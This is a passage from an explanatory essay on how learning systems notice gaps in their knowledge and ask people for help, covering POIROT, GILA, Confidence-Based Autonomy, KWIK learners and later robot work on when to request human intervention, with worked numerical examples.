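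Myers and colleagues do not explain the absence of questions. The schedule may have contributed, since the Army asked for a working system in about nine months instead of two years, and the developers left out some of the functions they had planned. The developers also guarded against bad procedures by letting only a small group of trained library builders teach new ones, because an untrained user might create a procedure that damaged important data. Most users could run procedures from the library but not create or change them. For later releases, the developers added checks for procedures that were likely to fail and for loops with suspiciously many repetitions.

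The Army concluded from questionnaires after a training exercise in May 2010 that the technology significantly improved operations and in some situations reduced hours of work to minutes. Much of the knowledge that made this possible came from questions people asked. A support team visited each site, collected information about how the unit worked, adapted the library to match, and refined the results with commanders and operators.

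Some gaps appeared only when one unit tried to use another's procedures. Each unit recorded its significant events in its own table, and a procedure taught in one unit referred by default to that unit's table. To move the procedure to another unit, an expert had to know how that unit organized its data and what the original teacher had intended. The teacher could have answered a question about this in a few words during the demonstration.

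## POIROT and GILA: learning from one example and listing what is missing

LAPDOG, the learner in the Army's planning software, used fixed preferences to guess what a single demonstration left out. DARPA's Integrated Learning program, which began in 2006, funded a more elaborate approach in which several learning programs would study the same demonstration, each by its own method, and the system would combine their results. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the two contracts at $24 million for BBN Technologies and $21 million for Lockheed Martin.

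BBN's team built POIROT (Plan Order Induction by Reasoning from One Trial), which learned to arrange medical evacuations. Lockheed Martin's team built GILA (Generalized Integrated Learning Architecture), which learned to remove conflicts between planned uses of airspace. POIROT's learners express their conclusions in a common language, and the system merges them into one procedure. Each GILA learner stores its knowledge in a form suited to its own method, and the learners cooperate mainly when solving a problem, by proposing competing solutions. A knowledge gap in POIROT can therefore appear as a missing or disputed part of a procedure before anyone uses it, while a gap in GILA appears, if at all, as a missing or poor proposal for a particular problem.

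### One gap's path through POIROT

*An Architecture and Language for the Integrated Learning of Demonstrations* (Burstein, Brinn and colleagues, 2007) describes a typical lesson. A person schedules several patients for transport to suitable hospitals, using web services that look up airports, find flights, and reserve seats and hospital beds. POIROT receives a record of these service calls, which contains every step but not the person's reasons for taking it.

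Suppose that for one patient out of four, the demonstrator checks whether a hospital has a free ventilator before reserving a bed, and no later call uses the result. Two of POIROT's learners generalize directly from the record. WIT treats the calls for each patient as a separate example and works out which steps can follow which, so it has only one example of the ventilator check. DISTILL looks for causal links, such as a reservation that needs a flight number from an earlier search, and finds nothing that depends on the check. The check might be essential for some patients or just an unnecessary precaution.

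When a component can't resolve an issue like this, it can post a learning goal on a blackboard, a shared database where components leave questions, hypotheses and results. A program called the learning moderator tracks open goals and activates a component whose declared abilities match the goal.

Meta-AQUA, an explanation program from the 1990s, would be suited to explaining the ventilator check. It tries to connect each observed step to one of the demonstrator's goals, using facts about the domain, a library of earlier plans and general patterns of explanation. If the library contains a plan in which a patient needed a ventilator on arrival, Meta-AQUA can infer that the check protects such patients. This gives POIROT a reason to put the check before the reservation whenever a patient needs a ventilator.

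This explanation could be plausible and still wrong, so POIROT's design also included experiments. One module, still under development in 2007, would plan how to vary the conditions in a simulated set of web services, and a planner would try out the learned procedure there. If a reservation succeeds without the ventilator check, POIROT learns that the service does not require the check. It learns whether the patient would be safe without the check only if the simulation covers that too, although the demonstrator could have briefly told it whether the check was necessary.

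The moderator can also identify an open question that no learner has reported. Once POIROT has a procedure for scheduling one patient and has to repeat it for the others, the order may matter. The moderator collects the order used in the demonstration and activates DRILL, a learner that looks for a rule, such as "critical patients first", that fits this order and excludes others. A single demonstration is weak evidence for such a rule. If two of the four patients are critical, a random order would still put them first one time in six.

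### An inventory of what a procedure lacks

*Goal-Directed Metacontrol for Integrated Procedure Learning*, by Jihie Kim, Karen Myers, Melinda Gervasio and Yolanda Gil, describes a more systematic way to produce learning goals. In their framework, a supervising program examines the state of the learning process, identifies problems and requirements, and posts goals that direct the other components. A goal can concern the knowledge to acquire, such as "find out when the ventilator check is necessary", or the process of acquiring it, such as "compare the two learners' versions of the procedure".

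Maven, a supervising program for POIROT, assembles the learned methods into task models, which are bodies of knowledge about the whole job, and keeps a list of issues and credits for each. According to IKCAP's *Moderating ActiVitiEs of iNtegrated (Maven)*, the issues include gaps, such as an action with no method for carrying it out or two actions with no preference between them; failures, such as a step that failed on a particular problem; and diagnoses of which part of the model was at fault. Credits include solving a problem and agreement among the models that succeeded.

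The two types of gap resemble Soar's impasses, but a Soar agent discovers its gaps only by getting stuck. Maven can find gaps by inspecting the procedure before anyone runs it. This is an advantage in evacuation planning, where the system could discover a missing step before it reserves half of the flights.

This kind of inventory covers only the actions in the model. If none of the patients in the demonstration had an infectious disease, the model may contain no action for isolating a patient, in which case the inventory won't list the method for it as missing. To find such gaps, Maven would need a list of the situations the job can involve, which is much of what the system was supposed to learn.

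*Developing a meta-level problem solver for integrated learners* (2008) explains that Maven has plans for achieving its goals and strategies for ranking them, and uses the history of achieved goals to assess progress. That measure counts the questions the system has closed. A wrong explanation from Meta-AQUA could close a question just as a right one would, unless an experiment later exposed the mistake.

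### POIROT's first test

The first year's test compared POIROT with 40 people, who received similar background information and practice with the same web services. The demonstration used 41 service calls, with 116 parameter settings, to schedule four patients. When scored automatically, people made about 87% of their choices of calls and settings correctly but got only about 55% of the right answers. Burstein, Brinn and colleagues report very similar preliminary results for POIROT. In *POIROT*, Burstein, Laddaga and colleagues (2008) describe the system after its first phase as "approaching human performance".

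These results came mainly from WIT and DISTILL. The test did not yet include some of the modules for subtasks and for the order of patients, and the team had not extended the scoring to errors in those areas. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether learning goals helped. POIROT also could not yet output a level of certainty for each hypothesis. The team planned to add this and improve the coordination of the components over the following year.

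### GILA's four learners

GILA's task was to resolve conflicts between requests for airspace. Each request covers a region on the map, a range of altitudes and a period of time for one military mission, and two requests conflict if they overlap in all three. GILA could change the altitude, time or position of either request, but some changes would defeat the purpose of a mission. For example, a missile has to reach its target, so an expert is more likely to shift its launch time than its path.

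*An Ensemble Architecture for Learning Complex Problem-Solving Techniques from Demonstration* (Zhang, Shrestha and colleagues, 2012) describes four learners that learn from the expert's changes. Three of them propose solutions, and they respond in different ways when they lack the knowledge they need.

| Learner | What it takes from the demonstration | How it resolves a conflict | What happens when it lacks a good answer |
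|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | Which type of change the expert makes to which type of mission, and by how much | Applies the best-scoring rule that matches | Chooses a change at random |
| Cost learner | Which changes the expert seems to consider costly | Searches for the cheapest change that works | May find no acceptable change |
| Case learner | Each conflict, stored with the expert's solution | Adapts the solutions to the most similar conflicts | Does poorly or fails |
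| Constraint learner | Safety limits, such as a maximum altitude | Makes no proposals, but checks those of the others | Has no limit to enforce |

When the rule learner finds that no rule matches, it makes a random proposal, which hides a gap that the system could easily have reported. In Soar, the same condition would cause an impasse.

### How GILA chose among proposals

A program called the meta-reasoning executive directs the work. It posts the highest-priority conflict, based on an order the case learner suggests, and collects the learners' proposals. GILA simulates each proposal to see which conflicts would remain, because moving one airspace can create a new overlap elsewhere. The executive discards any proposal that resolves nothing or violates a safety limit too severely. It then continues from the most promising partial solution and can return to an earlier one if that fails. It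 stops when no conflicts remain or time runs out.

To rank the partial solutions, the executive calculates the cost A of the changes so far, which includes penalties for smaller safety violations. It assumes that the remaining conflicts will cost as much on average as those it has resolved. With r conflicts resolved and m remaining, the estimated total is

wA + (1 − w)(A/r)m,

where w is a weight that the designers set. Suppose one partial solution has resolved 4 conflicts at a cost of 8 and has 10 left, and another has resolved 5 at a cost of 15 and has 9 left. With w = 0.5, their scores are 14 and 21, so the executive continues with the first. The cost of a change measures how far it departs from the expert's apparent preferences, so this score ranks the solutions without estimating the chance that any of them is right.

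The constraint learner does represent uncertainty. It assigns a probability P(ω) to each possible value ω of a safety limit and narrows the range as it observes the expert. If a proposal would raise an aircraft to altitude v, the safety checker calculates the expected violation,

∫ P(ω) max(0, v − ω) dω,

and rescales it so that it can compare violations of different kinds. Suppose the maximum altitude for a drone is equally likely to be 50,000, 55,000 or 60,000 feet. A proposal at 54,000 feet exceeds the first by 4,000 feet and the others not at all, so the expected violation is about 1,333 feet. If the checker knew that the limit was 55,000 feet, the violation would be zero. Uncertainty makes the checker more cautious, as it should. But the checker responds by penalizing or rejecting the proposal, and has no way to ask a person what the limit is.

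The checker examines the combined solution because the learners work separately, and two changes that are safe individually may break a rule together. In a test on five cases, the constraint learner improved GILA's results slightly. With it, GILA moved 30 of the same airspaces as the expert, compared with 27 without it, and made 18 moves that the expert had not made, compared with 20.

### GILA against 33 novices

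Zhang and colleagues could not find a comparable system, so they compared GILA with people. They recruited 33 Lockheed Martin engineers with no experience of airspace management and gave them a written account of everything GILA knew before its training. Each participant watched a video of an expert solving one scenario, practiced on a second and was tested on a third. The practice scenario included the initial and final states but not the steps between them. Each scenario had 24 airspace requests and 14 conflicts, and six groups of participants covered every possible order of the scenarios.

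Experts from outside the GILA team scored every step of each solution for qualities such as simplicity and suitability for the mission, without knowing whether a person or GILA had produced it. GILA averaged 95.4 out of 100 and the novices 90.5. GILA was also more consistent, with scores from 95 to 96, while the novice groups' averages ranged from 86.3 to 93.8. Novices tended to forget relevant factors as the conflicts became more complex.

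The blinding may not have been perfect, because GILA sometimes chose an altitude of 35,001 feet where people chose the conventional 35,000. The averaging is probably a bigger problem. One expert explained that an unacceptable altitude in one of the 14 conflicts would lower the overall score only from 4.83 to 4.81 on a five-point scale, although it could disrupt the whole day's flights. On the 100-point scale, that is a loss of 0.4 points. GILA's lead of 4.9 points is good evidence that its work was better on average, but a solution that scored 95 could still contain a dangerous mistake.

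### One learner at a time

For one combination of scenarios, the researchers also let a single learner make all the proposals, while the rest of the system still checked and ranked them.

| Learner making proposals | Conflicts resolved, out of 14 | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14 | 95.4 |
| Rule learner only | 14 | 81.2 |
| Case learner only | 7 | none |
| Cost learner only | 5 | none |

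By itself, the rule learner resolved every conflict but made some very large changes, including one that moved an altitude above 66,000 feet. With all three learners, the executive had smaller changes to choose from and preferred them. The safety checker ran in both versions, so it had apparently not learned a limit strict enough to rule out the large changes. The competing proposals improved the result even though no part of the system had identified the rule learner's solution as a mistake.

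The other two learners fell short for different reasons. The case learner fails when its library contains no similar conflict, a knowledge gap that another demonstration would help fill. The cost learner can miss a solution that exists because it searches only a coarse set of possible changes, so it needs a finer search. If both return nothing, the executive cannot determine which remedy the system needs. Maven's lists, which record diagnoses separately from gaps, were better suited to making that distinction.

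### Practice without a teacher

Both POIROT and GILA were supposed to improve by testing themselves. In GILA's practice phase, the learners solved a new problem together and then studied their own solution as if it were another expert demonstration. Over six scenarios, this raised the average score negligibly, from 0.9138 to 0.9156.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GILA did not take full advantage of practice and could not properly reconcile a solution it had found itself with an expert's lesson that contradicted it. The simulation could confirm that a solution removed all the airspace conflicts, but not whether an expert would have preferred another. Practice did help in individual cases. For example, GILA moved one airspace across the front line into enemy territory when it had not practiced, but changed an altitude instead when it had.

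Radhakrishnan, Ontañón and Ram (2009), in *Goal-Driven Learning in the GILA Integrated Intelligence Architecture*, tried to make practice more useful by adding learning goals. After a practice session, their module searched the record of GILA's reasoning for patterns of failure, such as a safety violation, a path the executive had to abandon, or a chosen proposal with confidence below a threshold. The module then sent the learners a corrected example, a warning not to repeat a solution, or a constraint that a better solution should satisfy. Each learner decided how to use this information, because the module had no access to the learners' internal knowledge.

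Only the case learner responded to these goals in the experiment. When a warning applied to one of its solutions, it recorded that the stored case behind that solution was the wrong one to retrieve for that problem. The share of the executive's chosen solutions that came from the case learner then rose from 14.5% to roughly a quarter, mainly because its proposals broke fewer safety limits. It is unknown whether GILA's complete solutions improved, because an expert would have had to grade them by hand, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues left that for later.

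### What disagreement can reveal

Disagreement between learners can help a system decide when to ask a person, because the system can detect it without knowing the right answer. It is less useful when several answers are acceptable. In one scenario, GILA handled three conflicts differently from the expert, by changing the other airspace or making another type of change, and its solution still scored 96. An assistant that asked about every such difference would ask many needless questions.

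Agreement between learners is reassuring only if they would have made different mistakes. Suppose two learners each resolve 100 conflicts that have one right answer. In 10 cases the demonstration was misleading, and both make the same mistake. In the other 90, each has an independent 10% chance of error, and they never make the same error. Both will be right in about 73 of the 90 cases and disagree in the other 17. Asking a person about those 17 removes every independent error, but the 10 shared errors remain among the 83 answers on which the learners agree. A third learner of the same kind would increase the number of questions to about 24 without catching any of the 10 shared errors.

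GILA's developers ran an experiment that shows how shared errors arise. They gave all the learners a demonstration in which the expert changed only altitudes, then counted the changes each learner proposed.

| Type of change | In the demonstration | Rule learner | Case learner | Cost learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 19 | 70 | 53 | 20 |
| Position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Radius | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
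| Time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The rule learner and the case learner both copied the bias, so comparing them would have revealed no disagreement about the type of change. The cost learner differed because its designers had given it a list of all the possible changes, and it tried the others whenever it could find no altitude change that worked. It did not get these alternatives from a better reading of the demonstration, and in a majority vote the other two learners would have overruled it.

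The developers also taught GILA wrong methods to confirm that it was learning from the demonstration instead of relying on built-in knowledge. The case learner adopted and used the wrong methods, which counted as a success in this test.

GILA's safety checker gives only limited protection against a bad demonstration, because it learns its limits from the same expert. If the expert flies a drone too high, the constraint learner rules out any limit that would forbid it. The cost learner, which supplies the executive's estimates, also assumes the expert chose the best available option. The proposal, its ranking and the safety check could therefore all repeat the expert's mistake. Zhang and colleagues state that GILA assumes a perfect demonstration, and they suggest learning from several experts as future work. Differences between experts could reveal a mistake that comparing the learners would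 not, since the learners all learn from the same expert.

POIROT's learners also had a common source. The later paper *POIROT* (Burstein, Yaman and colleagues, 2009) examines how inferences made while interpreting the record affect the quality of the learned models. If that first stage wrongly links two steps, several learners may build on the error and then agree with one another. Maven would count agreement among the successful models as a credit. POIROT's experiments were a better check than a vote in this respect, because they could catch such an error if it made the procedure fail.

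### Neither system asked for help

Neither POIROT nor GILA asked a person anything while solving a problem in these tests. They sent their learning goals to other components. Learners could use SRI's question catalog to consult the demonstrator during a lesson, but the planner that carried out POIROT's procedures had no step for consulting a person. GILA could abstain only by reporting that it had found no solution, which it did if it ran out of time or options.

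That form of abstention is a poor indicator of what a system doesn't know. When GILA had to solve problems without any demonstration, it searched by brute force and took about ten times as long, but its solutions scored only slightly lower overall, though it did worse on some of the harder conflicts. A person reading the output would not have known that the system had never observed an expert.

The evaluators graded POIROT's choices and GILA's solutions, but did not test whether either system could identify its weaker ones. The experts scored each of GILA's steps separately, so the researchers could have run at least a rough test by checking whether the steps with low confidence or conflicting proposals received the lowest marks. Without such a test, nobody could say which cases GILA should have handed to a person. The program did help pay for a robot learner, Confidence-Based Autonomy, that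 decided at every step whether to turn to a person.

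## Confidence-Based Autonomy: a learner that stops when unsure

In Confidence-Based Autonomy, unlike in POIROT and GILA, the teacher stays available while the robot practices. Before each action, the robot decides whether to act by itself or stop and request a demonstration. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes the algorithm and tests it on a simulated car. Two DARPA programs seem to have helped pay for the work. The acknowledgments list a subcontract from SRI alongside the contract that funded CALO, part of the PAL program. They also list a subcontract from BBN under a contract number that differs by one letter from the one Burstein and colleagues give for POIROT.

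### Two tests before each action

The robot learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. It represents each situation as a list of numbers, such as its distances to nearby cars, and chooses from a short list of actions. Each demonstration pairs a situation with the action the teacher chose. A classifier trained on these pairs outputs an action and a confidence level for each new situation.

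When the robot finishes an action, it reads its sensors and measures how far the new situation is from the most similar one in the demonstrations. The classifier then proposes an action and gives a confidence. The robot carries out the action only if the distance is below one cut-off and the confidence is above another. Otherwise it pauses and signals that it needs a demonstration. The teacher's answer becomes a new training example, and the robot carries out the action the teacher chose. At the start, the robot has no examples, so it asks about everything.

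While it waits, the robot keeps reading its sensors. If the situation changes before the teacher answers, the robot pairs the answer with the latest situation, since the teacher is probably responding to that one. The change may also remove the difficulty, such as when a car that was in the way moves on. Both tests then pass and the robot continues by itself.

Chernova and Veloso use two tests because a robot can need help for two reasons. The distance test detects unfamiliar states, which are very different from every demonstration, and is a form of novelty rejection. The confidence test detects ambiguous states, where similar demonstrations point to different actions, and is a form of ambiguity rejection.

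Confidence alone would miss some unfamiliar states. Suppose the demonstrations of one action, plotted as points, form a ring around an empty region. A classifier that summarizes these points by their average will be most confident at the center of the ring, where it has no examples. The distance test catches this case. Only low confidence reveals the problem in a place where the teacher sometimes went left and sometimes right, because the nearest demonstration is close by and the place would pass the distance test.

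### Setting the cut-offs

The distance cut-off is three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbor. The confidence cut-off is harder to set. Designers of earlier robot learners picked a single value by hand. Chernova and Veloso give an example in which a classifier gets every point right, yet a fixed cut-off marks 28% of the points as uncertain. A robot with that cut-off would ask many questions about things it already knew. Lowering the cut-off might make the robot act in other places where the examples conflict.

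Confidence-Based Autonomy calculates a separate confidence cut-off for each of the classifier's decision boundaries. It holds back some of the demonstrations, trains the classifier on the rest, and checks which of the held-back cases the classifier gets wrong. The cut-off is the classifier's average confidence in those wrong answers. If there are none, the cut-off is zero and the robot may generalize freely. The method works with several types of classifier. On one set of sample data, four types each got at least 98.5% of the cases right and at most 0.4% wrong, and left the rest for the teacher.

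Suppose a car describes its situation by its lane number and its distances to the nearest car in the left, center and right lanes, with negative numbers for cars behind it. It is in lane 3, and the distances are −10, 8 and 20. In the most similar demonstration, the car was also in lane 3 and the distances were −8, 11 and 14. The distance between the two situations is

√(0² + 2² + 3² + 6²) = 7.

If neighboring demonstrations are 2.5 apart on average, the distance cut-off is 7.5, so the situation is familiar enough. The classifier proposes moving left with a confidence of 0.72. On the held-back cases, it wrongly proposed moving left three times, with confidences of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, so the confidence cut-off for moving left is 0.65. The car moves left because 0.72 is above that cut-off.

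The car may ask a question at the same confidence if the classifier proposes a different action. Suppose the classifier's mistaken proposals to stay in lane had confidences of 0.80 and 0.90. The cut-off for staying is then their average, 0.85, so the car would pause at 0.72. It would also pause at any confidence if the nearest demonstration were 9 away.

One of the three known mistakes in this example has a confidence of 0.75, which is above the cut-off calculated from them. Chernova and Veloso used the average confidence of the mistakes so that a single noisy example could not have too much influence, and they suggest the maximum for designers who want more caution. The cut-off also does not depend on how much harm a mistake does. Chow's rule raises the cut-off when errors are more harmful, but this method gives a needless move into an empty lane the same weight as a crash.

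### Five ways to teach a car to drive

In the experiment, the learner's car drove at a fixed 60 mph among cars going 20 to 40 mph, on a road with three lanes and two shoulders. The learner could stay in its lane, move left or move right. The teacher demonstrated with a keyboard, and the simulator paused whenever the learner asked for help. All training began with the same 300 demonstrations, taken from about a minute of continuous driving.

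Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of choosing the remaining demonstrations. They tested the policy each one produced for 1,000 time steps on a stretch of road not used for training, and measured the percentage of time the car was touching another. A car that always drove straight in the middle lane would be touching another car 30% of the time.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Time in contact with other cars |
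|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trying to anticipate what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Learner, with one fixed confidence cut-off | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner, with calculated cut-offs | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, only to correct mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Learner's requests and teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

The learner identified the examples it lacked better than the teacher did. After the first 300 demonstrations, the learner with calculated cut-offs needed 204 more, while the teacher who tried to anticipate its needs gave 1,000. The teacher could not see the classifier's confidence and so had trouble telling which situations the classifier still handled poorly or when to stop.

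Only the two methods with corrections eliminated the collisions. To allow corrections, the program stores the situation in which it chose each action. If the teacher signals a different action while the car is still carrying out the program's choice, the program pairs the teacher's action with the stored situation. A teacher who sees the car getting too close to the one in front can therefore show the program that it should have changed lanes earlier.

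The complete algorithm, in the last row of the table, used 156 more demonstrations than corrections alone. Many of the learner's requests were unnecessary, because it would have chosen the right action anyway. But it had 188 collisions during training, compared with 278 for the learner that never asked. That is about 1.7 extra demonstrations for each collision avoided, which would be well worth it on a real road. In a simulator, where collisions do no damage, corrections alone may be the better method. That method demands more of the teacher, though, who has to watch constantly. When testing it, the researchers slowed the simulator from five frames per second to two so that the teacher could make accurate corrections.

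### Mistakes that passed both tests

Chernova and Veloso report that the learner requested 83% of the demonstrations in the complete algorithm. This figure apparently includes the 300 demonstrations of the opening session. If it covered only the 403 later ones, the remaining 17% would be about 69 corrections, but the teacher made 73 in the last 100 demonstrations alone. If it covers all 703, the teacher made about 120 corrections, and the learner requested about 70% of the demonstrations after the opening session.

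By this count, corrections rose from roughly 15% of the demonstrations between the opening session and the last 100 to 73% of the last 100. The car paused whenever an action failed either test, so every corrected action came in a situation close enough to the demonstrations and with confidence above the cut-off. These were confident mistakes, like the assistant's false belief about Room 4, and a person had to watch the car drive to find them.

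The version without corrections stopped asking after 504 demonstrations, but its car was still touching others 1.9% of the time, typically because it merged too close to another car and hit its bumper. When a learner like this stops asking questions, it may still be making mistakes that it has no way to detect.

The only teacher in the experiment was one of the paper's two authors, who knew how the algorithm worked. The comparison gives one result for each method, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The learner must also be able to pause, which a real car at 60 mph cannot safely do. The simulated traffic stood still until the teacher responded, whereas in Electric Elves, waiting for an answer wasted the time of everyone in the meeting room.

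The robot can also keep asking indefinitely about a choice that doesn't matter. If an obstacle is straight ahead and both sides are clear, a teacher may go left one time and right the next. These conflicting demonstrations keep the robot's confidence low, so it keeps asking. Chernova and Veloso extended the algorithm to recognize such conflicts and record that either action is acceptable.

In another extension, one person taught several robots at once. *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (Chernova, 2009) tested this with up to seven robots. Each robot waits when it is unsure, so the teacher can attend to the others. This works better for the robots' requests for help than for the teacher's corrections, because a teacher with seven robots is less likely to see one make a confident mistake.

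### Active learning and a guarantee against mistakes

Confidence-Based Autonomy is related to active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person labels. To learn from as few labels as possible, the program may ask about the cases it finds most ambiguous. *Reliable prediction*, a page on AI alignment, warns that this can produce "weird" questions that aren't informative. A program learning to read handwriting might ask about a blot halfway between a 3 and an 8. Confidence-Based Autonomy avoids this because the robot asks only about situations it has reached.

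Neither approach guarantees that the answers a program gives without help are right. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a type of learner, called KWIK, that does offer a guarantee. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how outputs depend on inputs. Inputs can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an opponent. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know", in which case it observes the correct output, possibly with noise. The whole run fails if any answer is off by more than ε.

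An algorithm qualifies as KWIK if the probability of a failed run is at most δ and the number of times it outputs "I don't know" stays below a limit, B(ε, δ). The limit is needed because a program that always output "I don't know" would never be wrong. Ideally, the limit grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

One of their examples is a bar whose owner wants to predict fights. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is in the bar, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is also there. With three regulars, Ana, Ben and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner keeps a list of the pairs that fit everything it has observed. If every pair on the list implies the same outcome for tonight's group, it predicts that outcome. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and then removes the pairs that don't fit what happens.

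| In the bar | Predictions from the remaining pairs | Learner's answer | Outcome and what it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Two predict a fight, four predict none | I don't know | A fight, so Cal is the peacemaker |
| Ana and Cal | Both predict no fight | No fight | None, as predicted |
| Ana | One predicts a fight, one predicts none | I don't know | A fight, so Ana is the instigator |

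On the second evening, the learner can answer without knowing who the instigator is. Each "I don't know" rules out at least one pair, so with three regulars the learner can say it at most five times. With 20 regulars the limit is 379, while a learner that memorized the outcome for each group might need to see more than a million groups.

The guarantee assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. Suppose instead that fights break out only when Ana and Ben are both present, and that Cal has no effect. After the first evening, the learner would still conclude that Cal is the peacemaker. If all three came in next, both remaining pairs would predict no fight, and the learner would confidently give that wrong answer. It wouldn't learn from the mistake, because in this framework the learner observes the output only after saying "I don't know". Chernova and Veloso's teacher could at least correct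 an action the robot took with confidence.

Avoiding all mistakes can also require a huge number of questions. To estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within ε, Li and colleagues show that

(1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

observations are enough. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% certainty, that is 738 tosses. In some problems, a learner that can guess does far better. If the task is to find which of n yes-or-no conditions must all hold, a learner that answers "no" when uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but the number of times a KWIK learner says "I don't know" may grow in proportion to 2^(n/2). With 40 conditions, that is 41 mistakes compared with something on the order of a million questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied learners between these extremes, which may make a few mistakes in exchange for fewer questions.

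KWIK was mainly meant to help programs explore, and a gap in a program's knowledge can prompt an experiment as well as a question to a person. In another example, a driver has tried one of three routes, at a cost of 13, and estimates from the data that the other two would each cost 14. The driver therefore never tries them or discovers that one costs only 12. A KWIK learner can work out that its data do not determine the cost of one stretch of that cheaper route, so it has a reason to try it.

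### Who decides when the person steps in

Confidence-Based Autonomy combined two approaches that later research on learning from demonstration divides into. *BlenDAgger (2026)* describes them as human-gated, where a person watches the robot and takes over when necessary, and robot-gated, where the robot asks for help when it is unsure or in a risky state.

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue that the person should decide when to take over. Their method builds on DAgger, an algorithm that collects an expert's actions in situations the learner has reached, since a learner's small errors soon lead it into situations the expert never encountered. They object that people drive worse when control passes back and forth, because the car no longer gives them consistent feedback. In their version, the person takes over when the car seems unsafe and keeps control until it is safe again.

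They also call the distance cut-off in Confidence-Based Autonomy ad hoc. Their alternative trains several neural networks and measures doubt by how much the networks' proposed actions differ. The system records the doubt each time a person takes over, and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these records. This bases the cut-off on human judgments of danger instead of an arbitrary multiple. But the person still has to watch the car throughout training and react quickly. The researchers also used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, and left its use during driving to future work.

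It is hard to watch many robots constantly. *Reward-DAgger (2026)* therefore has the robot request a takeover when its estimated progress on the task stalls. In simulation, this made the best use of human effort among the methods compared, and the researchers then used the same settings on four real tasks.

### Confidence in robots with large pretrained models

Many current robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models assign probabilities to their actions, but the probabilities mostly reflect how people acted in the training data. *CalVLA (2026)* points out that a robot can continue to act confidently after missing the object it was meant to grasp, because imitation doesn't explicitly teach a model whether its behavior will succeed. The same weakness caused the car's late collisions, though these robots are much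 more capable systems. *CalVLA* trains the model on the outcomes of its attempts, so that its action probabilities better separate successes from failures.

Other work adjusts or supplements the model's confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models (2025)* finds these models miscalibrated and proposes two simple corrections, one of which combines the confidences from several versions of the prompt. *INSIGHT (2025)* uses the model's uncertainty during a task to decide when the robot should ask for help. It was most reliable when people labeled the training data in detail. *VLAConf (2026)* scores the robot's closeness to successful demonstrations separately from its calibrated chance of success, much as Chernova and Veloso separated familiarity from confidence.

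Confidence-Based Autonomy requested a demonstration whether a state was unfamiliar or ambiguous. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) chooses its request to suit the problem. It generates ten possible actions and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, calibrated with conformal prediction, then compares the outcomes with the instruction. If several remain plausible, the robot asks which one the user wants. If none would do the job, it asks a person to take control and show it how.

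The table gives the average share of steps in which a person had to intervene. The ensemble method requests help when several trained networks disagree about the next movement.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues' method | Person decides (HG-DAgger) | Ensemble method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

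Yuan and colleagues attribute the ensemble's many requests to situations where several movements would work, such as different ways to grasp a cup. Chernova and Veloso had the same problem with obstacles, and the requests in *Diff-DAgger (2024)* were also designed to avoid it. The comparison counts a written question as a single step of intervention, which favors methods that ask such questions, but it does not count the time a person spends watching under HG-DAgger.

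### When a person's help is worth having

Chernova and Veloso assumed an expert teacher, but people's corrections are often poor. In *Q-OIL (2026)*, eight people familiar with remote robot control supervised simulated robots during training. They sensibly tended to step in when progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A robot that treated every correction as right would learn many bad actions.

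Asking a person is worthwhile only if they are sufficiently more likely to be right than the system. Confidence-Based Autonomy estimates something like its own chance of being right but assumes the teacher is right. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns about both the robot and the person helping it. Using 134 recorded missions in simulation, a network learned to predict how much progress a robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person helped. It learned to send alerts mostly when the robot was unlikely to progress by itself, and especially when help looked likely to be useful.

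In a test of the learned system, 20 people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while also checking the objects it had detected. Each person completed three 10-minute missions: one without alerts, one with fixed rules, and one with the learned system. The fixed rules sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds or covered no new ground for 10 seconds.

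| Average per mission | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square meters) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot asked less often and explored more, so many requests under the fixed rules had evidently been wasted. To check that people's help caused progress, Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without it. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square meters more with help. The simulated operators always responded at once, but real ones may delay or ignore an alert. Even with the learned system, more than a third of the alerts in the outdoor study did not lead to useful help.

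## Competency-Aware Machine Learning: reporting limits before the task begins

The robots in these studies called for help after a task had started to go badly. In January 2019 DARPA announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning program (CAML), which was meant to let people know what a machine could do before they gave it a job. With that information, a person could choose another machine, supervise more closely or do the job by hand.

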